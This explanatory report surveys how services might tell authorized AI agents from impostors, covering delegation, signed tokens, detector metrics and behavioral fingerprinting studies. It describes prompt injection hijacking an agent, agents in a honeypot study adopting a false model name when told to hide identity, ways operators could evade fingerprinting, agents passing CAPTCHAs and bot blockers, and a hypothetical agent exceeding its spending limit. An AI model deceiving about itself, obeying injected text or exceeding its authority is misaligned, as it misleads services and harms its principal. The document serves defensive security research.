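# Telling authorized AI agents from impostors by behavior and by cryptographic proof

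## What makes an agent an authorized delegate, and what makes it an impostor?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching websites, filling in forms, sending messages and paying for things. People now use agents for errands that involve other organizations' systems, such as a bank's or an airline's. This gives those organizations a new form of an old security problem. When an agent claims to act for a customer, the customer usually did send it, but sometimes a fraudster did, and the fraudster's agent may use the same model from the same company and run on the same software.

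The airline or bank can broadly either watch how the program behaves or ask for cryptographic proof that the customer gave permission. Judging either method requires knowing how an authorized program differs from a fraudulent one, but the difference may lie entirely outside the programs.

### Alice's flight

Alice wants to move her flight to a different day. She tells her agent to make the change by Friday and spend at most €200. Alice is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The company that runs the agent's software is the operator. The airline is the service, the party that must accept or refuse the request.

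The agent has two parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it, which gives the model tools, carries out the actions it picks and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" for the two working together. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical standards, describes the loop in which they work. In Alice's case, the harness would send the model her instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model would return a choice, such as looking up Thursday's flights. The harness would then call the airline's server, receive a list of fares and add it to the model's context. The loop would repeat until the change went through or the model stopped. The airline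 would see only a series of calls from the harness, and could not see the model or Alice typing.

Suppose a stranger finds Alice's surname and booking reference in a photo of her boarding pass. The stranger starts a copy of the same harness with the same model and gives it the same errand: Alice's flight, under €200, by Friday. The stranger might hold a grudge or want the airline to refund a fare difference to their own card. The two agents may send the airline identical requests, but only Alice's is an authorized delegate, an agent that has a principal's permission for the action it is attempting. The stranger's agent is an impostor because it acts as if it had Alice's permission when it does not.

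### Four questions that people merge

The question "Which agent is this?" includes at least four others: which software it is, who runs it, what the principal permitted, and what the agent is trying to do.

Alice and the stranger use the same software, so identifying it cannot distinguish between them. Heather Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software sent a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. She also distinguishes a piece of software from a running instance of it. A million customers may use the same travel assistant, but only one running copy was given Alice's errand.

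Knowing the operator helps the airline more, because it then has a company to complain to or block. But the stranger may have an account with the same operator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, puts the user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the receiving system in separate layers because authorization can fail between any two of them. For example, a user may ask for something the operator forbids, or the operator may expose a tool that this user has no right to use.

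The airline mostly needs to know what the agent is permitted to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) says a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for specific actions. The paper's list does not include which model the agent uses. Flanagan observes that a service may not need the human's name either, since it can sometimes establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who gave it.

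An agent with a valid permission can still use it for a bad purpose. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, poses separate questions about how to identify agents, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey the intent behind that action. The paper limits its first project to agents inside enterprises and defers work on "external agents from untrusted sources", which are nearly all the agents Alice's airline deals with.

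Confusing who is acting with whether they have permission leads to mistakes. Many agents today log in with their user's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, warns that such agents are indistinguishable from the user. If Alice's agent did this, the airline would think Alice was at the keyboard. The agent would be impersonating her, but it would not be an impostor, because it would have her permission. South wants agents to use their own identity instead and prove that the user has delegated permission to them.

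### Permission is a relation

The size of a model or the speed at which an agent clicks is a property of the agent, and one could in principle find it by examining the agent closely enough. Permission is different in kind. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat authorization as a relation: for every resource and every type of access there is a set of parties who have that access, possibly under conditions, and checking a request means looking up whether the requester belongs to the set. For Alice's errand one could write

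permitted(Alice, agent, flight change, price, day)

and this is true when the agent is the one she instructed, the price is at most €200 and the day is no later than Friday. Put the stranger's copy in the second place and the value flips to false, although nobody comparing the two programs line by line would find a difference. It also flips for Alice's own agent at midnight on Friday. Ibrahim and Li give the example of an employee who lets an email agent read her mailbox only from inside the corporate network, so that moving the agent outside the network is enough to end its authorization.

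Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same observation in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*: "Tasks sharing one model can differ in identity and grants." In their terms, Alice's *authority* is everything she may do with her booking, at any price. A *grant* is the part of that authority she passes to the agent, on her terms. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation that can widen the grant, as when the cheapest change turns out to cost €240 and the agent comes back to ask her. Alice cannot pass on more authority than she has, so if her fare does not allow changes, her permission does not let the agent make one.

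Most existing mechanisms cover only part of this relation. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) argues that current mechanisms establish identity and delegate authority but do not produce evidence that a specific request from a specific agent in a specific context satisfies the applicable policy. The paper proposes a proof that links the request, agent, context and policy, and presents this as a hypothesis to test.

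So the airline can ask for evidence that traces back to Alice, or it can look for signs of the stranger's purposes in how the stranger's agent behaves. Such signs aren't guaranteed, and in the flight example there may be none.

### Four cases to keep apart

The simplest fraud is to claim a permission that was never given. The stranger's agent tells the airline's chat desk that Alice wants her flight changed and supplies the booking reference, but offers no other evidence. South and colleagues describe a costlier version, in which a malicious agent poses as a hospital and submits fraudulent claims to an insurance company's agent.

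A stolen credential is harder to spot. The stranger has copied the digital pass that Alice's real agent carries, perhaps from a poorly secured log file, and the impostor presents it. The pass is genuine and Alice did agree to what it covers, but only for her real agent.

In the third case, Alice's own agent opens a web page while comparing fares and follows an instruction that someone has hidden there to pick a particular 5:40 a.m. connection for €195. Nobody has stolen anything. This is prompt injection, text placed where an agent will read it that makes the agent follow someone other than its principal. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells agent security software, describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that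 an attacker has induced to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's benefit. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data.

Finally, a genuine delegate can exceed its permission even when no attacker is involved. For example, the agent might spend €260, more than it was allowed, to change to the only seat left before the weekend. Flanagan also describes a travel agent program that goes over budget, and asks who should bear the cost.

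| Case | Did Alice send this agent? | Does her permission cover the action? | Impostor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented permission | No | No | Yes |
| Stolen credential | No | No, it covers another agent | Yes |
| Hijacked delegate | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Delegate over its limit | Yes | No | No |

In the strict sense, only the agent with the invented permission and the agent with the stolen credential are impostors. Alice did send the agent that spends €260, so it is not an impostor, but it is not an authorized delegate for that purchase either. The hijacked agent may act within Alice's terms or outside them. The 5:40 connection is within her terms, even though she would not like it. If the hidden text had told the agent to put the ticket in another passenger's name, doing so would have been outside her terms.

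Published threat lists classify these cases differently, and their assumptions matter. Dantuluri and Sundi consider four adversaries: the confused deputy, the token thief, the injected agent that acquires extra permissions, and the compromised sub-agent. All four start with a properly issued credential. The list omits an agent that has no valid credential and simply lies, because their model assumes the infrastructure has already authenticated every agent. That assumption is reasonable inside one company, but a public booking site cannot make it. The list in Surapani and colleagues comes closer to the airline's position, since it begins with calls made without sufficient authority.

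### Keys, signatures and tokens

Cryptographic proof uses key pairs, each made up of two linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

The older RSA scheme shows how this works with small numbers. An operator publishes 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7 secret. To sign the message "4", it raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The airline cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to "5", the check still yields 4, so the airline rejects the message. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the secret 7 by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and the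 signer first condenses the message into a short digest.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact message. To learn whose key it is, the airline needs a list or an authority that it trusts. The signature does not show that Alice agreed to anything, and it is not evidence about the model either. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text cannot make it disclose them. The software around the model therefore does the signing.

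A token is a digital pass that a server typically issues and signs. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the token has separate fields for the agent, the user on whose behalf it acts, the service that should accept it, the scope and the expiry time. Alice's token might authorize this agent to make one flight change for her at this airline, for up to €200, until Friday midnight. Because the issuer has signed the token, the agent cannot change 200 to 2,000 without invalidating the signature. Tokens in everyday use are much less detailed. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical scope such as "email.send" specifies neither the recipient nor the task.

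A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who finds one in a log file can use it. Proof of possession prevents this by requiring the agent to also sign with a private key bound to the token, which makes a copied token useless without the key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement, such as "this agent may act for Alice", that any service that trusts the issuer can check.

### How to read a detector's score

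Behavioral detection relies on classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. A typical classifier scores each request and flags those above a threshold. Suppose the airline receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them from impostors, and its classifier flags 80 of the impostors' requests and 45 of the 900 honest ones.

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of impostors' requests that it flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
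- The false positive rate is the share of honest requests that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random impostor's request scores higher than a random honest one: if that holds for 81,000 of the 90,000 possible pairs, it is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5.

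Precision depends heavily on how rare impostors are. If the same classifier screens 10,000 requests, only 10 of them from impostors, it catches 8 and raises about 500 false alarms. Its precision drops from 64% to 1.6%, even though its true and false positive rates are unchanged. A good F1 score on a test set that is half impostors is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would perform at the airline, where it would turn away the agents of some 500 honest customers.

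The classes a classifier sorts into matter just as much. Researchers also report F1 for classifiers that pick the right model or product out of several known ones, usually by computing F1 for each and averaging. A perfect 1.0 on that task means the classifier identified the software correctly in every test case. It would not help the airline tell Alice's agent from the stranger's, because both run the same software. If the two agents' requests receive the same distribution of scores, the AUROC for telling delegate from impostor is 0.5, no better than chance.

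## What can a service learn from an agent's behavior?

In the flight example, the airline received only a series of calls from the harness. Many agents instead open the airline's ordinary web page in a browser and fill it in much as a person would, and a script in that page can record how they do it.

### From key presses to a fingerprint

A service records an agent's behavior with event listeners, pieces of JavaScript that run when something happens on the page, such as a key going down or coming up, the pointer moving, the page scrolling or a field changing. Suppose an agent types "AI" into a search box. The listener logs the A key going down at 0 milliseconds and coming up at 10, then the I key going down at 15. The hold time is 10 milliseconds and the gap between keys is 5, which are roughly the averages for Browser Use, an open-source agent. People hold keys longer and pause longer between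 them, and both times vary much more.

A program then reduces the log of the whole visit to a fixed list of numbers, called features. These might include the average gap between keys, the length of each scroll, the curvature of the pointer's path and the share of keystrokes that delete something. Researchers collect these lists from visitors whose identity they know and train a classifier on them. The classifier is often a large collection of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average hold time is under 3 milliseconds. The pattern by which the classifier recognizes a visitor is called a behavioral fingerprint.

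A browser fingerprint consists of technical properties that the browser reports, such as screen size, fonts, plug-ins, time zone and the number of processor cores. It does not depend on what the visitor does. The site has it almost as soon as the page loads, and it normally stays the same for the whole visit.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared browser and behavioral fingerprints from the same visits. The researchers built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and gave each visitor a private copy at a random address so they knew who had produced each recording. Seven agents did tasks on the site: OpenAI's Atlas Agent and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, and 56 undergraduates made 546 in total. The researchers extracted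 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features from each visit, trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the rest.

The average F1 across the seven agents and the humans was 0.82 with browser features alone. With behavior alone it was 0.9994, or about one mistake in roughly 1,500 test visits. There were no mistakes when both were used.

Browser features did worse because some agents share them. On the same Mac, Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical browser fingerprints. The classifier labeled all three as Atlas Agent because most of the training visits with that fingerprint came from Atlas Agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that browser features may have separated humans from agents more easily than they would in practice, because the students used their own computers.

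These results are for closed-set identification, in which the classifier always picks one of the eight classes it trained on, even if the visitor belongs to none of them. The classifier was also trained on examples of every task in the test, and its accuracy drops on tasks it has not seen.

A service also needs time to collect behavioral data. The classifier's accuracy leveled off after about one minute of interaction when it used both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes when it used only behavior. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so an airline that relied on behavior alone might not reach its best accuracy until the booking was nearly complete.

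Wang and colleagues also turned on the two AI-bot controls in the free version of Cloudflare, a widely used web security service, and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while the researchers' own classifier recognized all seven. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. The comparison favored the classifier, which the researchers had trained on hundreds of recordings of these same agents on these same pages. Still, the result shows that site owners can't rely on a common free defense to stop agents like these.

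### Much of the signal comes from the harness

The typing patterns come from how each agent's software enters text. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas Agent and Comet paste text into a field all at once. ChatGPT Agent uses Ctrl+V even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude for Chrome normally sets the field's content directly, without pressing any keys. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern press keys, with average gaps of 1.4, 5.3 and 9.5 milliseconds, respectively.

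Browser Use and Skyvern publish their code, so Wang and colleagues could trace the typing patterns the classifier detects to numbers that programmers wrote into the harnesses. When a text is longer than 20 characters, Skyvern's code inserts everything except the last 20 at once and then types those with 10-millisecond gaps, which fits the measurement. Browser Use's code specifies an 18-millisecond gap and a 1-millisecond hold, but the web page recorded a 5.3-millisecond gap and a 10.2-millisecond hold, probably because the browser queued the events and processed them in bursts.

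The same goes for pointing and scrolling. All seven agents made the pointer jump from one click target to the next instead of moving it continuously. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that their harnesses give the model the page's underlying code. Atlas Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in short bursts, as expected if the model has to look at the page one screenful at a time.

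Instructions can change these habits. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type with keystrokes instead of pasting. Only Claude for Chrome switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys, and its keystrokes were less than a millisecond apart.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, provide more direct evidence that the harness matters. To fingerprint agents rather than models, they ran three open-source agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that used those companies' own models. Each of the six agents went through seven test pages 30 times, and 30 people did the same. A classifier using only behavior labeled every visit correctly. Since AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern shared a model, the differences between them must have come from the rest of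 the software.

Some pages revealed differences in the agents' designs. One had a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. The other four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Kang and colleagues attribute this to those agents planning the whole list of pages before starting, which made the last page the easiest to drop.

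### Traces in the connection

A service can also examine how a visitor connects, before the visitor clicks on anything. To open an encrypted connection, a browser sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. This message is part of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections, and the service can often tell from the list which software sent it. Each web request then carries headers, which are short fields containing details such as the browser's name and preferred language.

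Kang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence, this time adding three conventional web crawlers to the visitors. Accuracy was 77% from TLS, 82% from headers and 86% from the timing of requests. The crawlers were very easy to recognize, which inflated these figures. For the six agents and the humans alone, the average F1 is about 0.64 from TLS and 0.70 from headers. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents connected in nearly identical ways, and neither the TLS classifier nor the header classifier ever identified the Google agent correctly.

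Other agents could be detected from their headers. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers contained combinations that Kang and colleagues say no real browser would produce. But some of the connection evidence probably reflects the computer rather than the agent. For example, the preferred order of encryption methods can depend on whether the processor has built-in support for one of them, so the same agent might look different on another machine.

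Connection evidence is useful because it works quickly. With all four kinds of evidence combined, the average F1 exceeded 0.6 after three requests, when there was still little behavior to examine.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI agents to a set of test sites. They found that a combination of network, header and browser properties could distinguish all six from humans and from each other, without behavioral analysis. *FP-Agent* reported a weaker result from browser properties, but it did not use network evidence, so the two findings are compatible. Behavior is therefore not the only way to recognize an agent product, and a site may prefer evidence that is available on the first request.

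### Identifying the model

The model also leaves traces. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) attempts to identify which of 14 models is driving a browser agent from the actions and timings that a website can record. The most detailed study of both models and harnesses, *Say Shibboleth* (2026), examines agents that break into computers. For this study, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can study them. These decoys require an agent to do something revealing before it can reach its goal.

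One decoy imitates a server that holds access keys for electricity substations. The agent must state which model it runs on to open a session, then write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note to obtain the keys. The defender can analyze this writing if the model's name is missing or obviously false.

The agents usually gave their own model names, though often not at the first attempt. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six other models before itself. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ignored placeholders and a list of names that agents commonly give in place of their own, most of them retired models, and accepted the first plausible name that remained. This rule alone identified the right model out of 15 in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy.

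They classified the writing by counting sequences of two to five characters, giving more weight to the rarer ones, and comparing the resulting profile with stored profiles of the 15 models. The closest profile was the right one in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the models do write differently. The two methods together reach 90% to 92%, but most of that accuracy comes from agents answering a question truthfully.

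The researchers then told agents running six of the models to hide their identity and gave them a false name to use. The agents used the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepted any plausible name.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a declared name only when the database has a writing profile for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This rule raised accuracy under concealment to 79%. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models that were not in the database. An operator could presumably evade the rule by having the agent claim to be one of the 15 models in the database.

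Writing style reveals little about the harness, so the researchers looked for ways the harness itself affects what reaches the server. One decoy has a log file that appears to leak several passwords and access tokens. The OpenClaw harness shortens a password in a web address before the model can read it. If the agent then tries to log in with the shortened version, the defender has good evidence that it runs in OpenClaw. Hermes Agent leaves that password alone but shortens the tokens, while OpenCode and Claude Code change nothing. Harnesses also have different time limits, so the decoy leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the agent's side stops waiting.

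The researchers worked out their rules before the runs, and these rules identified the correct harness out of the four in 92% of cases. Three of the six misses were short sessions in which the agent triggered too few of the tests. The other three resulted from the model's own behavior, such as making calls one at a time in a harness that could have run them together. The result for Claude Code is less certain than the others because Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of its apparent traces could belong to the model.

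### What the labels are

These studies report high scores for several different tasks, and in none of them is the task to decide whether an agent has permission.

| Study | What the label is | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Product, or human | 7 agents and humans | F1 of 0.9994 from behavior |
| Kang and colleagues | Product or framework, or human | 6 agents and humans | 100% accuracy from behavior |
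| Pasquini and colleagues | Model | 15 models | 90–92% from names and writing |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Harness | 4 harnesses | 92% from the harness tests |

Wang and colleagues say they study detection "regardless of intent". They sent every agent that visited their site, so their recordings include no impostors, and the same is true of the study by Kang and colleagues. In the honeypot study, every agent was an attacker. A classifier trained on any one of these datasets can't learn to tell authorized delegates from impostors, because each dataset contains only one of the two.

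No published study seems to label real website sessions by whether a principal had authorized the agent. A search of preprints found only some that came close.

The closest study is *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026). Shavit invented 12 principals, each with its own pace and mix of email, calendar and file tasks, and assembled sessions for them from logged agent runs. In some sessions, another person takes over partway through. The best behavioral detector caught 24% of the events after a takeover at a false positive rate of 5%, where guessing would catch 5%, even though Shavit had chosen an intruder whose mix of tasks was as different as possible from the victim's. This result is far from 0.9994, though the data is synthetic and richer behavioral evidence might do better.

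Shavit also tested sessions in which injected text had hijacked the agent. Behavioral detectors caught 7% to 12% of the malicious calls, whereas checking each call against a plan derived from the user's request caught 76%. Whoever runs the agent can make that check, but Alice's airline can't because it never receives her instructions.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) reports detecting 99.7% of agent impersonation in simulated card payments made by simulated agents. The system's inputs include the spending limit the customer has set and a score for the agent's identity, so the figure doesn't show how well behavior would work without that information.

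*SudoBench* (2026) labels requests by authorization. It pairs a request from a user who has the necessary permission with the same request from a user who does not, and tests whether the agent responds correctly to each. This measures the agent's judgment when it has the list of permissions. It does not test whether an outside service could infer authorization from the agent's behavior.

### The case for fingerprinting

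The main argument for fingerprinting is that it also covers agents that don't identify themselves. A site can publish a file of rules for bots, keep a list of known bots or accept signed requests, but Wang and colleagues point out that all of these depend on the bot's cooperation. Malicious operators can decline to identify their agents, and honest ones may not bother. Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern did not take part in Web Bot Auth, a system for signing web requests, and an agent that does take part can choose which requests to sign. Wang and colleagues therefore propose using fingerprinting alongside signatures, as a fallback for unsigned traffic.

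A label identifying an agent's product, model or harness is enough for some purposes. A publisher that wants to charge bots for access, or keep them out of its visitor statistics, needs to know that a visitor is a bot and perhaps which one. Kang and colleagues want to help sites control scraping, and Pasquini and colleagues want to track which models and harnesses turn up in attacks over time.

If someone logs in with Alice's password, the airline may be able to tell from its behavior that the user is a program, probably Skyvern. If the program identifies itself as Comet, that is probably false, and the airline has a reason to ask for more evidence. But if it identifies itself as Skyvern, the airline still does not know whether Alice sent it.

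## Do behavioral detectors still work when agents change or adapt?

A behavioral fingerprint describes how an agent behaved when it was recorded. Skyvern types with 10-millisecond gaps because a programmer wrote that number into its code, and it could be changed quickly. An honest developer might change it to speed up the product, or a fraudster running a private copy might change it to stop looking like Skyvern. Either way, the airline's classifier would still be comparing new visits with old recordings.

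### The precedent of web crawlers

Site owners had this problem long before AI agents, mainly with crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk. *FP-Crawlers* (Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2020) describes some early detectors. One classified 71.6% of visitors correctly from their request headers, and 95% once it also used the pattern of their requests over time. Another looked for key presses and mouse events to catch programs that posted spam on blogs, on the assumption that a human visitor has to use a mouse and keyboard.

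Browser fingerprinting was meant to detect crawlers faster. Vastel and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites in December 2018 and found 291 that blocked crawlers, 93 of them using fingerprinting. They then tested the method against crawlers they had built with altered fingerprints. It caught crawlers that other techniques missed, but someone who knew which properties a site collected could evade it with little effort.

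Machine learning researchers had already encountered this problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting inputs altered to fool a neural network, and defeated all ten by adapting their attacks to each one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that many academic studies still tested defenses only against fixed attacks, which often don't reflect how a resourceful adversary adapts.

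In the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, the classifiers achieved near-perfect scores, but neither study tested them on agents altered to evade detection.

### A different harness, task or website

*Known By Their Actions* shows how well behavioral fingerprints still identify models when conditions change. The researchers gave each of 14 models 1,050 tasks on live websites. Two sets of tasks involved answering questions from Wikipedia, and two involved finding products on Amazon. Every model ran in the same harness, Midscene.js. The researchers extracted 41 features from each session, such as the average pause between clicks and the share of clicks near the top of the screen, and trained a separate classifier for each task set.

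The headline F1 of 0.96 in *Known By Their Actions* is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Some other models scored about as high on particular tasks, but the average across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, and the lowest score for any model was 0.45. Guessing would score about 0.07, so the models clearly behave differently, but a site would still often misidentify them.

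To test the effect of the harness, the researchers then had six of the models repeat two of the task sets in Browser Use.

| Sessions used for training | Models | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task set as the test | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Other task set on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Both task sets on the same website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
| Other website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
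| Same harness as the test | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| Other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

The classifier did no better than guessing when the agents ran in a new harness. The harness determines which actions are available and the model chooses among them, so the classifier learns to recognize the combination rather than the model alone. Training it on data from both harnesses restored most of its accuracy.

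Changing the task hurt performance less on average, but performance still collapsed in some cases. The classifier recognized Qwen3.5-27B almost perfectly on one set of Wikipedia questions, with an F1 of 0.97. When it had trained only on the other set, its F1 for the same model was 0.02.

Detection also gets somewhat worse when the model runs on unfamiliar server software. For three models, average F1 was 0.94 to 0.97 when the training data covered both server programs tested, and 0.83 to 0.84 when the test sessions came from a program the classifier had not seen. An operator could switch programs overnight to save money without anyone outside the company knowing.

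Some of these weaknesses matter more to the airline than others. It can record agents doing its customers' errands on its own website, so it does not need a fingerprint that works on Amazon. A security company that sells one detector to thousands of sites has a harder job, because the detector has to work on all of them. The visitor chooses the harness, so neither the airline nor the security company controls it.

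### Agents that nobody has recorded

All those scores are for closed-set identification. To test the open-set case, in which some visitors are unknown, the researchers left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13, and checked whether it could tell the left-out model's sessions from those of the known models.

The classifier could flag models it had not trained on, but only weakly. Most of the AUROC scores were above 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognize in the closed-set test, when the classifier had trained on it, but as an unknown model it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, and only 0.38 on one of them. On those three sets, the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it had trained on.

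This matters for impostors because a fraudster with a private, modified harness is an unknown agent by design. Identification also gets harder as the number of known agents grows. Average F1 fell from about 0.97 with two candidate models to between 0.74 and 0.78 with 14, and a busy public website could be visited by far more than 14 combinations of model and harness.

The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50, and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. An agent that goes straight to Alice's booking and changes one date might not produce 100 events.

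### Delays, standard instructions and retraining

*Known By Their Actions* also tests whether random delays between actions can mislead its classifiers. Much of the fingerprint consisted of timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. The delays sharply lowered average F1, but retraining the classifiers on delayed sessions restored most of the accuracy. The retrained classifiers relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed.

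Standard instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers told four models to follow the same browsing procedure on one of the shopping task sets, average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44. The models had all changed their behavior but still differed from one another, and retraining on sessions with the new instructions raised F1 to 0.96. A classifier trained on equal numbers of sessions with the old and new instructions scored 0.89 on the old and 0.91 on the new.

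The side that adapted last has the advantage. An operator can change an agent so that it evades a classifier trained on its earlier behavior. The site can then retrain the classifier on recordings of the changed agent and recover most of the lost accuracy, until the operator changes the agent again.

Fitting a classifier for 14 models took about three seconds, and a third of the recordings was enough for nearly full accuracy. Collecting all the recordings took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models that the researchers did not run themselves. An airline could afford to repeat this whenever a popular agent changed.

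But the airline can only do so for agents it has access to. It can label a recording "Skyvern" because it ran Skyvern on its own pages. It can't run a fraudster's private agent, so it would first have to learn which past visits were the fraudster's, perhaps from customers who complained about changes they never requested. By then the fraudster may have switched to a different version.

### Getting past the barriers and still standing out

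Fayolle and colleagues also tested whether common defenses stop their six agents. They protected their test sites with rules for bots, CAPTCHAs (checks meant to tell people from programs), a tool that makes each visitor's computer solve a small math problem, and several Cloudflare products. Some sites combined these defenses. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past all of them, except that Claude for Chrome failed one CAPTCHA when it ran on a different model.

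Yet all six were still identifiable. Fayolle and colleagues report that a classifier using all the network, header and browser evidence labeled 99.3% of test visits correctly, and one using only browser properties labeled 93.1% correctly. An agent can evidently solve a site's entry puzzle and still be easy to identify if the site has recordings of that agent for comparison.

Features that vendors sell as "stealth" often backfired. Google's reCAPTCHA let the ordinary versions of Browser Use and Crawl4AI through but blocked both in stealth mode. Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth settings could produce combinations of properties that real browsers rarely have, which made the agents more conspicuous. Stealth mode sometimes helped, however, as when Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools stopped ordinary Crawl4AI but not its stealth version.

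*Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of detecting AI agents on phones. When the agents imitated people, the accuracy of simple rules, such as a limit on the pause between actions, fell toward chance, but trained classifiers often stayed above 90% accuracy in social media apps.

Older detectors may also fail because nobody designed them to detect AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish human visitors from conventional bots, then tested them on an AI agent's sessions. Three of the four classified 30% to 39% of those sessions as human. When the researchers added "AI agent" as a third class, with labeled examples, the classifiers recognized every agent session in the test.

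Two limits of the test weaken that perfect result. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent was filling in forms, searching and reading, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart. The agent was also always Claude, working through one browser automation tool. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the signal to that tool and not to the model's reasoning, so it should last only as long as agents use similar tools. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reported a newer test in which existing detectors accepted a purpose-built agent as human, although the timing between its actions still offered defenders a signal.

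None of these results will stay current for long. Fayolle and colleagues saw several of their agents change during their four-month study, and they describe bot detection as a game of cat and mouse.

### From the laboratory to real visitors

Fresh recordings help only if they resemble the visitors a site actually gets. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Song, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a mismatch can affect classifiers built for a different problem, identifying which website somebody is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. Researchers usually train and test these classifiers on traffic from a scripted browser, which follows links automatically. Song and colleagues instead paid 30 people to browse 20 websites.

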